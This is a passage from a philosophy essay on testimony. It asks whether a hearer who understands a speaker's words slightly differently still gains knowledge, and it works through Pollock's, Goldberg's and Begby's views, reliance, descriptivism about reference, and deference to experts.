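The conversation succeeds in three ways. John gains some information, since both understandings rule out colour 1 and colour 7. If he disagreed with Anna, she could settle the matter by showing him a photograph, because the house is colour 4, and that makes both contents true. And if the only other house on her block is colour 1, he can find hers.

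Now suppose Anna's house is colour 2 and the other house is colour 6. John still gains the information that her house is not colour 1 or colour 7. But a photograph would no longer settle the disagreement, because he would reply that colour 2 isn't green. He would also go to the wrong house. The two contents are exactly as similar as before, so Abreu Zavaleta concludes that similarity can't explain these three kinds of success, and proposes a separate explanation for each.

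He explains the exchange of information by relevant entailment. A truthmaker for a content is a state of affairs that would make it true and is wholly relevant to whether it is true. A falsitymaker is a state of affairs that would make it false in the same way. The subject matter of a content consists of all its possible truthmakers and falsitymakers. A content P relevantly entails a content Q if:

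- every possible truthmaker for P has a possible truthmaker for Q as a part; and
- everything in Q's subject matter is part of something in P's subject matter.

The second requirement excludes irrelevant consequences. "The house is green" entails that the house is green or Lisbon is in Portugal, but Lisbon isn't part of the original statement's subject matter. Anna and John exchange information because their contents share a relevant entailment, such as that the house is one of colours 2 to 6.

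On Abreu Zavaleta's account, a disagreement is more than verbal if the same actual facts make both contents true or make both false. He explains practical success in terms of practical equivalence. Roughly, two contents are practically equivalent for a goal in certain circumstances if the ways of doing what one should do are the same whether the first or the second is true. For example, when the two houses are colours 4 and 1, going to the one John calls green is the same action as going to the one Anna calls green. He regards the three kinds of success as independent, with none more fundamental than the others.

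Practical success is a poor standard for knowledge. A hearer who believes that the milk is no more than three days old may make good coffee with it even if it is five days old. But her belief is then false, so it isn't knowledge. Whether a belief is useful may also depend on circumstances that neither the speaker nor the hearer knows about, such as the colour of the other house on Anna's block.

Shared entailments are more promising. Abreu Zavaleta does not present them as a theory of testimony, but Pollock considers using them as one. The hearer would then learn only what follows from each of two things, what the speaker asserted and what the hearer came to believe. On this overlap view, John would learn from Anna only that her house is one of colours 2 to 6.

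Pollock's first objection is that neither of them knows what the overlap is. If John knew that it extended from colour 2 to colour 6, he would believe only that the house is one of those colours. Instead he believes that it is one of colours 3 to 6, and will tell others so. Sometimes a hearer can identify part of the overlap, and Pollock accepts that someone who wants milk for her coffee may be confident that the speaker isn't talking about milk mixed with ketchup. But if two people see the situation very differently, the overlap may be too small to be informative.

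In the milk example, however, the overlap is as large as it could be, because everything the speaker asserted follows from what the hearer believes. When the milk is five days old, she is wrong that it is within the three-day limit but right that it is no more than ten days old. It would be odd to say that she has learned nothing. But if someone asked her whether the milk was less than ten days old, she would infer the answer from a false belief, and philosophers disagree about whether a person can gain knowledge that way. The overlap view identifies something true that she could have learned, but it doesn't show that her actual belief is warranted.

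### What the speaker would accept

Pollock also discusses Buchanan's (2010) proposal that a speaker often means a proposition type, a template that the hearer can complete in different ways, rather than one particular content. For example, a host who says that every beer is in the bucket may not mind whether his guests think of every beer he bought for the party, every beer in the flat or every beer on offer. A guest understands him if she completes the template in any way that his intentions allow. The proposal gives "close enough" a clear meaning without a measure of similarity, and explains why the host would not feel misunderstood by a guest who chose a slightly different completion.

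Pollock objects that a speaker may be indifferent about some details but not others. The speaker in the milk example may not mind whether the hearer thinks of the fridge as the one in the kitchen, the communal one or the one with the dent. But if he knows that the milk is five days old, he does not mean her to believe that it is three days old at most, so her content falls outside the range he would accept. Pollock expects this to be common, especially between strangers, and Peet raises a similar worry.

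The example shows that hearers can miss the range, but not that they usually do. Whether they usually do depends on how wide the range is, which varies with what the speaker knows. A host who bought the milk this morning might be happy for his guest to assume a limit of three days, a week or ten days, because he knows that the milk satisfies all of them. A host who knows only that the milk is less than ten days old can be happy only with the ten-day limit. So a well-informed speaker often leaves more room for harmless misunderstanding, even if he hasn't thought about the different interpretations.

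### Passing it on

People often repeat what others have told them, and small differences in meaning can then add up. Fodor and Lepore note that similarity of meaning is plausibly not transitive, so A can be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C. Cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not much like explosions.

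Suppose someone says that the walk round the lake is easy, and three others pass this on in the same words. Let the letters stand for details that they might take "easy" to include: the walk is flat (a), short (b), dry (c), signposted (d), smooth underfoot (e) or free of cattle (f). In this invented example, the four people have these contents in mind:

{a, b, c} → {b, c, d} → {c, d, e} → {d, e, f}

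Each person shares two of their three details with the person before, but the first and third people share only one, and the first and fourth share none. The first speaker said that the walk was flat, short and dry, and the fourth person believes that it is signposted, smooth and free of cattle. She may be right, but the first speaker might not know whether the walk has any of the features she believes it has.

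Pollock raises this problem for both the overlap view and Buchanan's. On the overlap view, each pair of neighbours may have something informative in common, but only the minimal content of the sentence is certain to be shared along the whole chain. On Buchanan's view, a single content can belong to many proposition types. A hearer may choose a content that the speaker would accept, then repeat the speaker's words while allowing a different range of completions. The next hearer can choose a content that the second speaker would accept but the first would not. Pollock concludes that accepting either view means abandoning the traditional picture, on which a chain of testimony leads back to someone with independent warrant for the same content. Buck-passing is then harder to explain, because the person at the start may have no warrant for what the person at the end believes.

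In the lake example, each person drops the oldest detail and adds a new one, so the contents diverge as quickly as possible while neighbours still share two details. In practice, changes might cancel out, because most people expect similar things of an easy walk. Someone could also check with the first speaker. But if each person's content only has to be similar to the previous person's, nothing guarantees that the first and final contents will be similar.

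The standards of same reference and same truth conditions do not have this problem. If each hearer's content has the same truth conditions as her speaker's, the last content in the chain has the same truth conditions as the first. If each hearer's content merely follows from what she was told, as when {a, b, c} becomes {a, b} and then {a}, everyone in the chain is right as long as the first speaker was, but the last person learns only that the walk is flat.

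## The reliance objection and its replies

Goldberg, in *Anti-Individualism* (2007), argues that people pass on knowledge easily, even to strangers, only because a shared language has public norms that fix what their words mean. He then argues from these norms to content externalism. An opponent can reject the first step by denying that the hearer has to recover exactly what the speaker asserted. If recovering a similar content is enough, people might pass on knowledge using private meanings that roughly agree, without public norms. Goldberg therefore has to show that a similar content is not enough, and he argues this by asking what a hearer who accepts one is relying on.

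### Goldberg's argument

A hearer relies epistemically on testimony, in Goldberg's sense, when she bases her belief on the implicit assumption that the testimony meets the standard it ought to meet. Some philosophers think this standard is knowledge, and others think justified belief is enough. Goldberg's argument is compatible with either view.

He also gives three conditions for a belief based on testimony to be knowledge. The speaker must be reliable, meaning that he would have made his statement only if it was true. The hearer must have a reliable way of working out what the speaker said, and she must be able to tell reliable testimony from unreliable testimony.

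Adler, in a review of *Anti-Individualism*, draws attention to what the hearer gains by relying on a speaker. On Goldberg's view, the hearer's belief can have more support than her own reasons and well-functioning mind could give it, because it also draws on the support that the speaker has. The man on the telephone has not seen any test results, but the nurse has, and if he relies on her, those results help support his belief.

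The reliance objection can then be set out as follows:

1. A hearer gains knowledge through testimony only if she relies epistemically on the speaker, meaning that she relies on him to have produced reliable testimony.
2. To do this she must rely on him to have represented the world correctly, so she has to recover and accept his representation of it.
3. A hearer who accepts a different content, however similar, does not recover or accept his representation.
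4. She therefore does not rely epistemically on him. At best, she relies on her own content being likely to be true, given its similarity to his.
5. This substitute lacks three features of knowledge through testimony: the speaker's privileged position towards what the hearer believes, her right to pass the buck to him, and her right to blame him for error.
6. So a hearer who accepts a merely similar content does not gain knowledge through testimony.

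To defend the second premise, Goldberg needs reliance to mean more than trust. The hearer must trust the speaker for something that the speaker has actually vouched for. The man on the telephone thinks he is relying on the nurse, and Goldberg's definition gives him some support, since he assumes that her statement meets the standard for testimony and is wrong only about which statement she made. But he is like a traveller who reads the Saturday column of a timetable on a Sunday. The traveller trusts the railway company, which may be perfectly reliable, but it has not vouched for the train he is waiting for.

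The fourth premise does not say that the man's belief has nothing to do with the nurse's reliability. Let p be what she asserted and q what he believes. The chance that he is right is

P(q) = P(q | p) × P(p) + P(q | not p) × P(not p).

Suppose, with invented figures, that she is right 98% of the time, and that q is true in 95% of the cases where p is true and in 10% of the cases where p is false. He will then be right about 93% of the time. If she were right only 60% of the time, he would be right only 61%. So how often he is right depends heavily on how often she is, even though they understand "flu" differently.

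Goldberg could accept all this and say that it is the wrong kind of dependence. A woman who predicts rain from her neighbour's aching knee also depends on the knee being a good guide to the weather, but she isn't taking anyone's word for it. The fifth premise is supposed to show that the man on the telephone is closer to her position than he realises.

### What the substitute loses

A speaker who asserts something presents himself as well placed to know it. The nurse has seen the influenza test results, and she presents herself as an authority on who has influenza, not on who has a heavy cold with a fever. She may even know that two of the patients have influenza but no fever. She would then reject what the man believes, and he would be wrong to regard her as an authority for it.

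If the man's sister challenges him, he will refer her to the nurse. According to Goldberg, a hearer may pass the buck in this way because the speaker has further support for the belief. But if the sister rings the ward and asks how the nurse knows that everyone has a fever, the nurse can fairly reply that she never said so.

Blame works similarly. If the nurse had said something false, the man could have complained to her. But if one patient has influenza without a fever, his belief is false even though her statement is true and well supported, so she has done nothing wrong.

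These losses are real but partial. Adler defends close contents with examples of everyday vagueness, such as a host who says that a dinner party starts at six. She and her guest may differ over whether this allows for five minutes' delay or twenty, but Adler thinks they understand each other well enough for most practical purposes. Suppose that the host allows twenty minutes and the guest five. If dinner started at five o'clock, what she said was false on either understanding, and a guest who arrived at six and missed the meal could blame her. His belief turns out false without giving him grounds for complaint only if dinner starts between 6:05 and 6:20, because what she said was then true as she understood it. Her reasons for expecting dinner at about six also give some support to his more precise belief.

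So the guest keeps much of what Goldberg thinks he loses. Goldberg could answer that the guest relies on the host only for what their contents have in common, which is that dinner will start by twenty past six. But the guest believes something more specific, and the similar-content condition is meant to allow that belief.

The right to blame is also the weakest of the three signs of reliance. Goldberg holds that at least one party to a misunderstanding deserves blame for it, and that the norms of their shared language determine who. In his example, a speaker says that President Bush is in Galveston but means Houston, where Bush is. The hearer may blame the speaker, because what the speaker literally said is false.

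Adler doubts that someone is always at fault when a hearer relies on a speaker's word and ends up with a false belief. He once offered to help a person who looked ill, and said that he was an emergency medical technician but not a doctor. He was entitled to be called Dr Adler, so his words were bound to mislead a little, but they were the sensible thing to say, and the listener would have been sensible to take them at face value.

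### Contents that represent the same thing

In 2021, Pollock replied that the objection assumes, without stating it, that similar contents represent different states of affairs. Goldberg describes a similar content as one that will *likely* be true when the speaker's testimony is reliable. He also complains that on the similar-content view the hearer need not recover "how the speaker is representing the world to be". Both remarks make sense only on that assumption.

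Pollock uses "state of affairs" loosely, for whatever a content represents. What a content represents depends on what its concepts represent and how they fit together. On the finer notion of content, two different contents can represent the same state of affairs, as "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" do. A hearer who grasps one when the speaker asserted the other has still understood how the speaker represents the world, and if the speaker is right, the hearer must be too.

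Suppose the nurse tells the man that Dr Lindqvist is on call tonight. She thinks of Dr Lindqvist as the senior consultant on the ward, and he thinks of her as the surgeon who repaired his mother's hip. The nurse has checked the rota, so she is well placed to know whether Dr Lindqvist is on call. If his sister doubts it, he can refer her to the nurse, and if Dr Lindqvist is in Portugal, he can blame the nurse for misinforming him. All three features are present again, although the contents differ.

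Pollock therefore proposes a stricter version of the similar-content condition:

*A hearer gains knowledge through testimony only if the content she accepts represents the same state of affairs as the content the speaker asserted.*

The hearer must also have grasped her content reliably. On a similar-content view, this means she could not easily have arrived at a content outside the permitted range.

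The reply works against the objection as Goldberg states it. Someone who prefers the coarser notion of content will say that the nurse and the man share a content, so their difference is not a mismatch. On either notion of content, their different ways of thinking about Dr Lindqvist do not prevent reliance.

But the guarantee covers only truth, and the speaker's support may not always carry over. Suppose the nurse wrongly believes that a Dr Mensah repaired the mother's hip. The sister, who has forgotten the surgeon's name, rings the ward and asks whether the surgeon who repaired her mother's hip is on call tonight. The nurse doesn't find Dr Mensah on the rota and says no. She has excellent evidence that Dr Lindqvist is on call, but she can't use it to answer a question put that way. This should worry Fregeans in particular, because they distinguish contents finely to allow for someone who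 has good reason to accept one and doubt the other. Pollock could fairly reply that the man can still get the nurse's support by asking about Dr Lindqvist by name. He adds to her testimony his own knowledge of who Dr Lindqvist is, and if he were wrong about that, he might not be thinking of the same woman.

More seriously, the condition excludes every hearer whose content represents something even slightly different from what the speaker's represents, including the man who takes flu to be a heavy cold with a fever. It is also unclear how often the condition is met. Goldberg argues separately that content internalists cannot explain why people's concepts would match closely enough, and Pollock answers by appealing to the descriptions people use to fix what their concepts refer to.

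### Contents that follow from what the speaker said

Suppose the nurse says that everyone on the ward has had the flu, and she means the staff as well as the patients. This time she and the man have the same concept of flu, but he takes her to mean only the patients. He believes only part of what she asserted, so he fails Pollock's stricter condition. But it seems harsh to deny that he has learned from her that all the patients have had the flu.

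There are good reasons to agree with Pollock that warrant may carry over in such cases. If p entails q, then on any evidence q is at least as probable as p:

P(q | E) ≥ P(p | E).

The hearer's belief that the patients have all had flu is at least as probable as the nurse's statement that the staff and patients have all had it, given whatever evidence she has. If his sister challenges him, he can refer her to the nurse, who can defend his belief by defending her own statement. His belief can be false only if the nurse's statement is also false, so if one patient has not had flu, he can blame the nurse.

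The entailment reply needs a restriction. A teacher might state some axioms of geometry to a pupil who takes her to be stating a theorem that follows from them. If the theorem is false, so is at least one of the axioms. But if the teacher has never considered the theorem, she isn't an authority on it, and she may be unable to defend it. She might even have an argument against it that she doesn't know is faulty. The reply works best when the speaker could easily see that the hearer's content follows from her own. It should also exclude irrelevant consequences, as Abreu Zavaleta's requirement about subject matter does.

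The main difficulty with this reply is that it works only when the hearer's content is weaker than the speaker's. If the nurse means only the patients and the man includes the staff, his content is stronger than hers, and a healthy porter makes him wrong but not her. Hearers have no particular tendency to err on the weaker side. They fill in what a speaker leaves unsaid from their own beliefs, which can easily make their contents stronger than the speaker's in some respects and weaker in others. In the milk example, the reply works only if the speaker's and hearer's limits are swapped. The conversation would be the same either way, and neither person would know which limit belonged to whom.

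### Readings the speaker should have foreseen

Speakers usually have some idea of how others will take their words, and people expect them to be careful. If a sensible hearer is likely to understand a sentence slightly differently from the speaker, perhaps the speaker should be responsible for that reading too. The hearer could then rely on her for the content he understood, even if she never had it in mind.

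Goldberg would resist this suggestion because he thinks speakers are responsible primarily for the literal meaning of what they say. In his example, someone asks whether Smith is having an affair, and the speaker replies that Smith has been spending a lot of time with a certain woman in New York. The speaker gives his audience evidence of an affair but doesn't present himself as knowing that there is one. Goldberg concludes that the speaker isn't responsible for suggesting an affair in the way he is responsible for his literal statement.

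Adler thinks this is right for some suggestions but not all. He adapts an example from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, the founders of relevance theory, in which one person asks another whether he would drive a Mercedes. The second person answers that he wouldn't drive *any* expensive car. He hasn't mentioned a Mercedes, but his answer makes sense only if he means that he wouldn't drive one. Sperber and Wilson hold that a speaker takes full responsibility for such an implication.

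In *Communicating Testimonial Commitment*, Vesga (2023) develops a theory of what speakers are responsible for beyond the literal meaning of their words. In one example, María and Gabriel are planning a barbecue and have everything except charcoal, with time for only one trip. Gabriel, who is from out of town, offers to go, and María tells him that there is a store down the road. It would be odd for him to ask whether the store is open or sells charcoal, because her remark would be no help unless both were true. If the store is closed, she can explain that she thought it was open, but she can't reasonably protest that she never said it was.

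In a second version, Jane wants a barbecue and Sam wants an indoor party, which would need decorations instead. Sam offers to go to the store, and Jane tells him the same thing. Both kinds of party need supplies, so she is still committed to the store being open. But now it makes sense for Sam to ask whether it sells charcoal, because they have not agreed to buy any. Vesga concludes that the goals people openly share, together with the information available to both, determine what a speaker testifies to.

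Vesga's examples are not cases of mismatch. On this account, María told Gabriel, in part, that the store was open, so he has understood her correctly. But the account allows a speaker to be answerable for something she didn't privately intend, as the foreseeable-reading reply requires. It also suggests a limit, because shared goals don't settle everything. For example, wanting milk for coffee doesn't determine whether the milk may be three days old or ten.

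The reply also has to explain why being answerable for a belief should make someone an authority on it. Begby's *Lexical Norms, Language Comprehension, and the Epistemology of Testimony* (2014) gives an example in which someone is answerable for a belief without being an authority on it. Gus knows that peanuts are legumes and not, strictly speaking, nuts. He takes brownies to his daughter's nursery and announces that there are no nuts in them. Suppose he has put peanuts in. What he means is true, but anyone who understands him in the ordinary way will believe something false, and a child with an allergy could die.

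Gus should have foreseen how people would take his words, and the parents can blame him. But he was not in a good position to tell them that the brownies contained no peanuts, because he knew that they did. If a parent's belief is challenged and she refers the challenge to him, he can correct the belief but not support it. So when a hearer's reading is foreseeable, the hearer regains the right to blame the speaker, but the speaker still lacks a privileged position from which to support the belief.

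Begby uses the example against Goldberg's view that literal meaning is what matters in testimony. He argues that the speaker's authority attaches to what she means by her words, because that is what she has grounds for. He also gives the example of someone who can't tell elms from beeches but says that Denmark has many beautiful elm trees. A hearer may grasp the public meaning of this sentence perfectly, but he should not rely on the speaker for its truth.

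Goldberg's answer to the elm example is that the same-content condition is only one requirement for knowledge, and this speaker fails another because she is not reliable about elms. But Begby's argument still makes the objection's second premise harder to apply. If speaker and hearer share only the public meaning, the hearer accepts a content that the speaker may have had no grounds for. A fellow botanist who knew how Gus talks would do better, although she would accept a content other than the literal one.

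Begby also argues that people hold speakers to ordinary usage because odd usage makes it harder to learn from one another, not out of respect for linguistic norms as such. This gives speakers a reason to consider how others will take their words, and the reply is much stronger when they have done so. Suppose a host bought the milk this morning, realises that her guests have different standards of freshness, and says there is milk in the fridge because she thinks it will satisfy all of them. She has good grounds for a guest's content as well as her own. That guest can refer a doubter to her, and if the milk turns out to be older than she thought, it seems fair to blame her even if it still meets her own standard.

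### A good belief by another route

One can also accept the objection's conclusion but deny that much follows from it. Perhaps the man on the telephone isn't relying on the nurse's word in the strict sense, but has a belief warranted in another way, which may even amount to knowledge. Lackey's soprano example, in *Testimonial knowledge*, shows that testimony can cause knowledge without being its basis, and one could say the same of hearers who slightly misunderstand what they are told.

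This would need an account of how these hearers do learn. Unlike Audi's hearer, who scales down a boaster's claims, the man on the telephone doesn't reason his way to a different content. He can't be basing his belief on the similarity between his content and the nurse's, because he has no idea that they differ. More plausibly, he has a habit of believing what he takes people to be telling him, and this habit usually leads him to the truth. Similarly, someone whose watch runs a minute fast will usually be right about whether she has missed her train, even if she doesn't know it's fast.

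This reply can cover all three kinds of case. When the hearer's content represents the same thing as the speaker's or follows from it, his belief is at least as likely to be true as her statement. In the milk example, the hearer's habit is good only if the household usually has fresh milk.

The reply is harder to accept the more common mismatches are. If they were rare, one could reasonably treat them as exceptions. But if they are as common as Pollock argues, most of what people call learning from others is something else. Goldberg would find this unwelcome too, since his argument for public norms starts from the claim that people pass on knowledge all the time.

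Someone who dislikes this result may want to loosen the strict sense. Peet, in *Testimonial Knowledge Without Knowledge of What is Said*, argues that a hearer can gain testimonial knowledge that p without knowing that the speaker asserted p. If so, passing on knowledge requires less grasp of the speaker's act than one might expect. But Peet's claim is about what the hearer must know about the assertion, and it doesn't follow that knowledge is passed on when she believes a different content from the one asserted.

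The table shows how the four replies deal with three cases. In the milk example, the speaker's limit is ten days and the hearer's is three.

| Reply | Dr Lindqvist, thought of in two ways | Staff and patients, taken as patients only | Milk in the fridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contents represent the same state of affairs | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The hearer's content follows from the speaker's | Covered, though the speaker may not recognise the hearer's way of thinking | Covered | Not covered, unless the limits are reversed |
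| The speaker should have foreseen the reading | Covered, if she could expect people to think of Dr Lindqvist in that way | Covered, if she could expect people to leave out the staff | Restores blame if she could expect stricter limits, and the rest only if she has grounds to think the milk is fresh |
| The belief is warranted, but not through testimony in the strict sense | Warranted | Warranted | Warranted only where the milk is usually fresh |

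The milk example is the hardest case for all the replies, and it is also the kind of mismatch that Pollock's later argument suggests we should expect most often. Her same-state-of-affairs condition protects people who think about one thing in different ways, but her argument about informative content depends on differences in what people take a sentence to require. Pollock points out that the reasons to doubt that people share contents in these cases are also reasons to doubt that they share truth conditions. She still thinks Goldberg's position is too strong, and cites work by Peet as well as her own reply.

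The case of the host who bought her milk this morning suggests where Goldberg goes wrong. Her guest needs her to have good grounds for the belief he actually forms and to be willing to stand behind it. She can do both without sharing his exact idea of freshness. Sameness of content matters because, if they did share that idea, her grounds for what she said would automatically be grounds for what he believes. But the objection works only if this is the only way to connect his belief to her grounds, and there are others. When the host knows only that the milk is less than ten days old, the connection is missing and Goldberg's verdict looks right. A guest who believes that the milk is at most three days old can't claim her authority for that belief.

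### What would follow for justification

Even if the objection succeeded, a hearer whose belief differs slightly in content from what the speaker said might still be justified in holding it. Suppose that the man on the telephone has a twin brother who also rings the ward. The nurse tells them the same thing, and they have the same reasons for thinking her honest and competent. Only one brother shares her concept of flu, and neither can tell whether he is the one who does.

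On an individualist view, testimonial justification depends on the hearer's own reasons and abilities, so the brothers seem equally justified. *The Nature of Testimonial Justification* (2014) identifies three explanations of testimonial justification. On one of them, the hearer infers that what the speaker said is true from the fact that she said it. Both brothers could make this inference. One would start from a slightly mistaken premise about what she said, but he would have as good a reason to accept it as his brother would have to accept the correct one.

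Goldberg rejects individualism. In *Anti-Individualism*, he compares two hearers who have equally good reasons and equally sound minds, but only one of whom has a reliable speaker. He concludes that the hearers differ in what they know and in how much warrant their beliefs have. He considers it more controversial to claim that justification also depends on a hearer's social surroundings, but he has continued to defend that claim. *Testimonial reliance* (Goldberg 2022, in print 2024) argues that reliance on a speaker has epistemically relevant features that individualist theories of justification cannot represent. *What epistemologists of testimony should learn from philosophers of science* argues that individualist accounts also fail to capture what philosophers of science require of a justified belief in a hypothesis, because scientists acquire so many of their beliefs through testimony.

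If Goldberg is right about both reliance and justification, the brother who misunderstands the nurse may be less justified than his twin, even though he was no less careful, because her test results don't support his belief in the way they support his twin's. He still has whatever reasons he had for trusting her and for thinking he understood her, and for a reductionist, those reasons were what justified his belief in the first place. Non-reductionists, including Goldberg, allow a hearer to trust a speaker without such reasons. A hearer who had none and misunderstood the speaker would have little to justify his belief, unless the right to take people at their word extends to what he reasonably, but wrongly, thought they said.

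## How different concepts can refer to the same things

Pollock's reply to the reliance objection applies to hearers whose contents represent the same state of affairs as the speaker's. Goldberg's second objection is that if content internalism is true, there will be few such hearers. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a belief close enough in content to a reliable statement will probably be true. But he thinks internalists cannot explain why people's contents would be close enough, often enough, for testimony to spread as much knowledge as it does.

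For an externalist, the nurse and the man on the telephone can apply the word "flu" quite differently and still both talk about influenza, because their community helps to fix what the word stands for. On many internalist theories, what a word stands for depends on how the individual is disposed to apply it, so if the man applies "flu" to every heavy cold with a fever, those colds are what he is talking about. Goldberg raised this objection against the looser similar-content condition, but it is even harder to answer for Pollock's stricter condition, which requires people to represent exactly the same thing.

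They must also do so reliably, even when they have never met. As Begby describes Goldberg's view, a hearer assumes that the speaker's words mean what they would mean if the hearer said them, adjusting for words such as "I" and "here". A tourist who hears from a stranger that there is a red house two blocks along can remove the quotation marks from the stranger's sentence, remember the information and act on it. This takes almost no effort, but it works only if the tourist and the stranger use their words for the same things.

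### Descriptions that fix reference

Pollock's answer relies on descriptivism about reference, the view that a speaker's word refers to whatever fits the description she associates with it. If she thinks of Gödel as the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, her word "Gödel" refers to whoever proved that. This view is weaker than descriptivism about meaning, on which the description is also what the name means.

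In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued against simple descriptivism. Suppose historians discover that a man named Schmidt proved the theorem, and that Gödel stole the proof from him. According to simple descriptivism, someone who knows only that Gödel proved the theorem has been using "Gödel" to refer to Schmidt. Most people think instead that she has been referring to Gödel and has a false belief about him. Kripke concluded that a name refers to the person connected to the speaker by the right causal chain, which runs back through other people's use of the name, whether or not that person fits the speaker's description.

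Simple descriptivism would not help the internalist anyway. If a teacher thinks of Gödel as a logician who lived in Princeton, and her pupil thinks of him as the man who proved the incompleteness theorem, then descriptivism implies that they are talking about different people in Kripke's story, where Schmidt proved the theorem.

Hartry Field replied in 1994 that Kripke's case shows how people draw inferences, rather than revealing a special relation between names and things. On his view, all there is to the reference of "Gödel" is that it refers to Gödel if he exists and to nothing if he doesn't. When people hear the story about Schmidt, they infer that Gödel didn't prove the theorem. They could have inferred that Gödel was baptised "Schmidt" and never called himself "Gödel", but nobody does. So they will give up the belief that Gödel proved the theorem, but not, roughly, the belief that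 Gödel is the main causal source of what they believe under that name.

Frank Jackson, who thinks that descriptions fix reference, argued in 1998 from the method that critics of descriptivism use. They describe an imaginary situation and ask what a name refers to in it. Jackson reasons that speakers who can answer must be relying on some property included in the description, and he takes this to be the property they really associate with the name, even if they cannot state it. For "Gödel", it might be the property of standing at the start of the chain of uses that led to their own. Pollock adds that what fixes reference for a person may be a prototype or an ability to recognise something, as long as it shows in her judgements about cases.

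A defender of Kripke could answer that people can judge what a word refers to without their judgement fixing its reference. A shopkeeper can tell real banknotes from forgeries, but his way of telling them apart doesn't make them real. Pollock doesn't try to settle this, and argues only that if this kind of descriptivism is defensible, internalists can use it to explain how people learn from testimony.

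Both sides assume that most speakers would judge the Gödel case in the same way. Earlier experiments suggested that people vary, sometimes using names as simple descriptivists would predict and sometimes not. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, failed to reproduce this variation in seven of eight tests of how people use names. They also found that people's answers to direct questions about reference could change unpredictably with the wording. The results on usage favour Pollock, since her argument depends on people having similar habits of inference rather than similar theories of reference. But the experiments concern proper names, and words like "flu" may work differently.

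### Deferring to experts

Pollock extends the strategy from names to concepts in general. People who know that they only partly understand a word typically treat one belief about it as settling what it refers to. For a concept c, that belief is roughly this:

*c is whatever the actual experts talk about when they use the word for c.*

Burge's patient thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, but he also takes arthritis to be whatever actual doctors call "arthritis". In his own community, this criterion picks out an inflammation of the joints, so he is wrong about his thigh. In Burge's imagined community, it picks out a wider range of ailments, so he may be right. His concept can be the same in both communities, as internalists require, and still refer to different things because the doctors use the word differently. The word "actual" ties the criterion to the doctors around him, so he can imagine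 doctors using "arthritis" for broken legs without concluding that arthritis would then be a kind of fracture.

Pollock can therefore agree with Burge that the patient is talking about arthritis and is mistaken about it. He also avoids an awkward consequence of the internalist account on which the patient has a private concept covering the ailment in his thigh. On Pollock's view, the doctor really does contradict the patient, who has a good reason to back down.

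The man on the telephone may be in the same position. He thinks of flu as a heavy cold with a fever, and what his belief represents depends on whether he would give this up. Suppose the nurse tells him that one patient tested positive for influenza but never had a fever. If he answers that some people must get flu without a fever, he was relying on the medical use of the word all along, and his belief represents the same thing as her statement. If he insists that this patient can't have had flu, he was talking about something else.

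Two people can refer to the same thing using different criteria. One may defer to doctors about what counts as flu and another to whoever studies the disease, and they will refer to the same disease as long as these groups agree. However, not everyone can defer. If the doctors also meant by "flu" only whatever the experts call flu, the word would refer to nothing in particular, so some people must be able to identify the disease in another way.

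A radical holist has a further difficulty, because the criterion itself uses concepts, such as those of an expert and of talking about something, that on her view people don't share either. People's concepts of an expert can differ, but they must at least pick out the same people, and deference can't explain why they do without going in a circle. The internalist can answer that a child recognises whom to ask long before she could describe an expert, but this answer relies on some similarity in people's abilities that deference does not create.

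Pollock concludes that different personal concepts will refer to the same things about as often as externalists think people share concepts. Externalists support their view by appealing to ordinary judgements about cases like the patient's. If most speakers would make these judgements, they have the dispositions that the internalist needs. If not, externalism loses much of its support too.

This works well against externalists whose argument relies on such judgements. But some externalists hold that shared reference doesn't depend on deference at all. They can treat people's judgements as evidence of what a word refers to, and say that it refers to the same thing even for the occasional speaker who persists in judging differently. For Pollock's internalist, that speaker is talking about something else, though the two views agree about most speakers.

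### Why speakers are so uniform

Even if speakers have similar dispositions, one may wonder why they do. Goldberg (2007) answers the wider question of why people can understand each other by appealing to public linguistic norms. The chapter *Public linguistic norms* in *Anti-Individualism* describes these as standards for using and interpreting words correctly. They are public because they come from a language that belongs to the whole community, and because people presume, unless something suggests otherwise, that speakers and hearers are answerable to them.

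Some philosophers think that hearers can reliably understand strangers because parents, teachers and friends encourage people to use words in the usual way and discourage odd uses. Begby attributes a similar view to Donald Davidson, on which a hearer has ordinary inductive grounds for interpreting a stranger in the usual way, since the other people she has met use their words as she does. Goldberg objects that a particular stranger might happen not to have received the relevant corrections, in which case the hearer would misunderstand him. Goldberg therefore thinks that her success with other strangers would not be reliable enough for knowledge.

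Begby argues that norms cannot do better. A norm is a standard for how people ought to speak, and it can exist no matter how many people break it. If every driver in a town ignores the speed limit, a pedestrian who wants to know how fast the cars will come is better off watching the road than reading the sign. Similarly, a hearer needs people to actually use their words in the same way, and the existence of a norm doesn't ensure that they do.

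Goldberg could say that speakers have internalised the norms. But Begby asks how they did so, and the obvious answer is that other people taught and corrected them. Whether a given stranger has internalised a norm is then as contingent as whether he has picked up a habit. Goldberg falls back on the claim that the norms fix a sentence's literal meaning even when the speaker has not mastered them. But as the example of Gus and the peanuts suggested, a hearer who recovers only the literal meaning may get a content for which the speaker has no authority.

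Begby's own explanation is that people learn their language from each other, and can do this only while also learning about the world from each other. Begby thinks they then keep their usage similar because this makes it easier to go on exchanging information. This explanation fits the way people usually correct a mistake, which is by talking about the thing rather than the word. They tell Burge's patient that arthritis occurs only in the joints, not that English speakers reserve the word "arthritis" for joint ailments.

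Goldberg and Begby disagree less than they seem to, because both trace deference to people's reliance on each other for knowledge. They disagree about whether norms have to come first. Begby's view is more convincing as an account of how people actually use words, since a standard that speakers may not know or follow cannot by itself explain what they do. But his account doesn't show that there are no such standards, and an externalist may still want to use them to explain what it is for the patient to be wrong.

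Pollock agrees with Goldberg that correction would be unlikely to give everyone the same definition of every word. But she thinks it could easily teach people to defer, which is a much simpler habit. A child who has been corrected enough times learns that others may know how a word is used better than she does, and she can apply this to words on which nobody has corrected her.

Some invented figures illustrate how much a general habit of deferring helps. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of having learned the standard definition of any given word, independently of other words and other people. If a statement contains five such words, the speaker and hearer will both have all five standard definitions only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). But if 99% of people have learned to defer, two strangers will both have the habit about 98% of the time (0.99² ≈ 0.98), however many words the statement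 contains.

### Whether correction leaves reliability to chance

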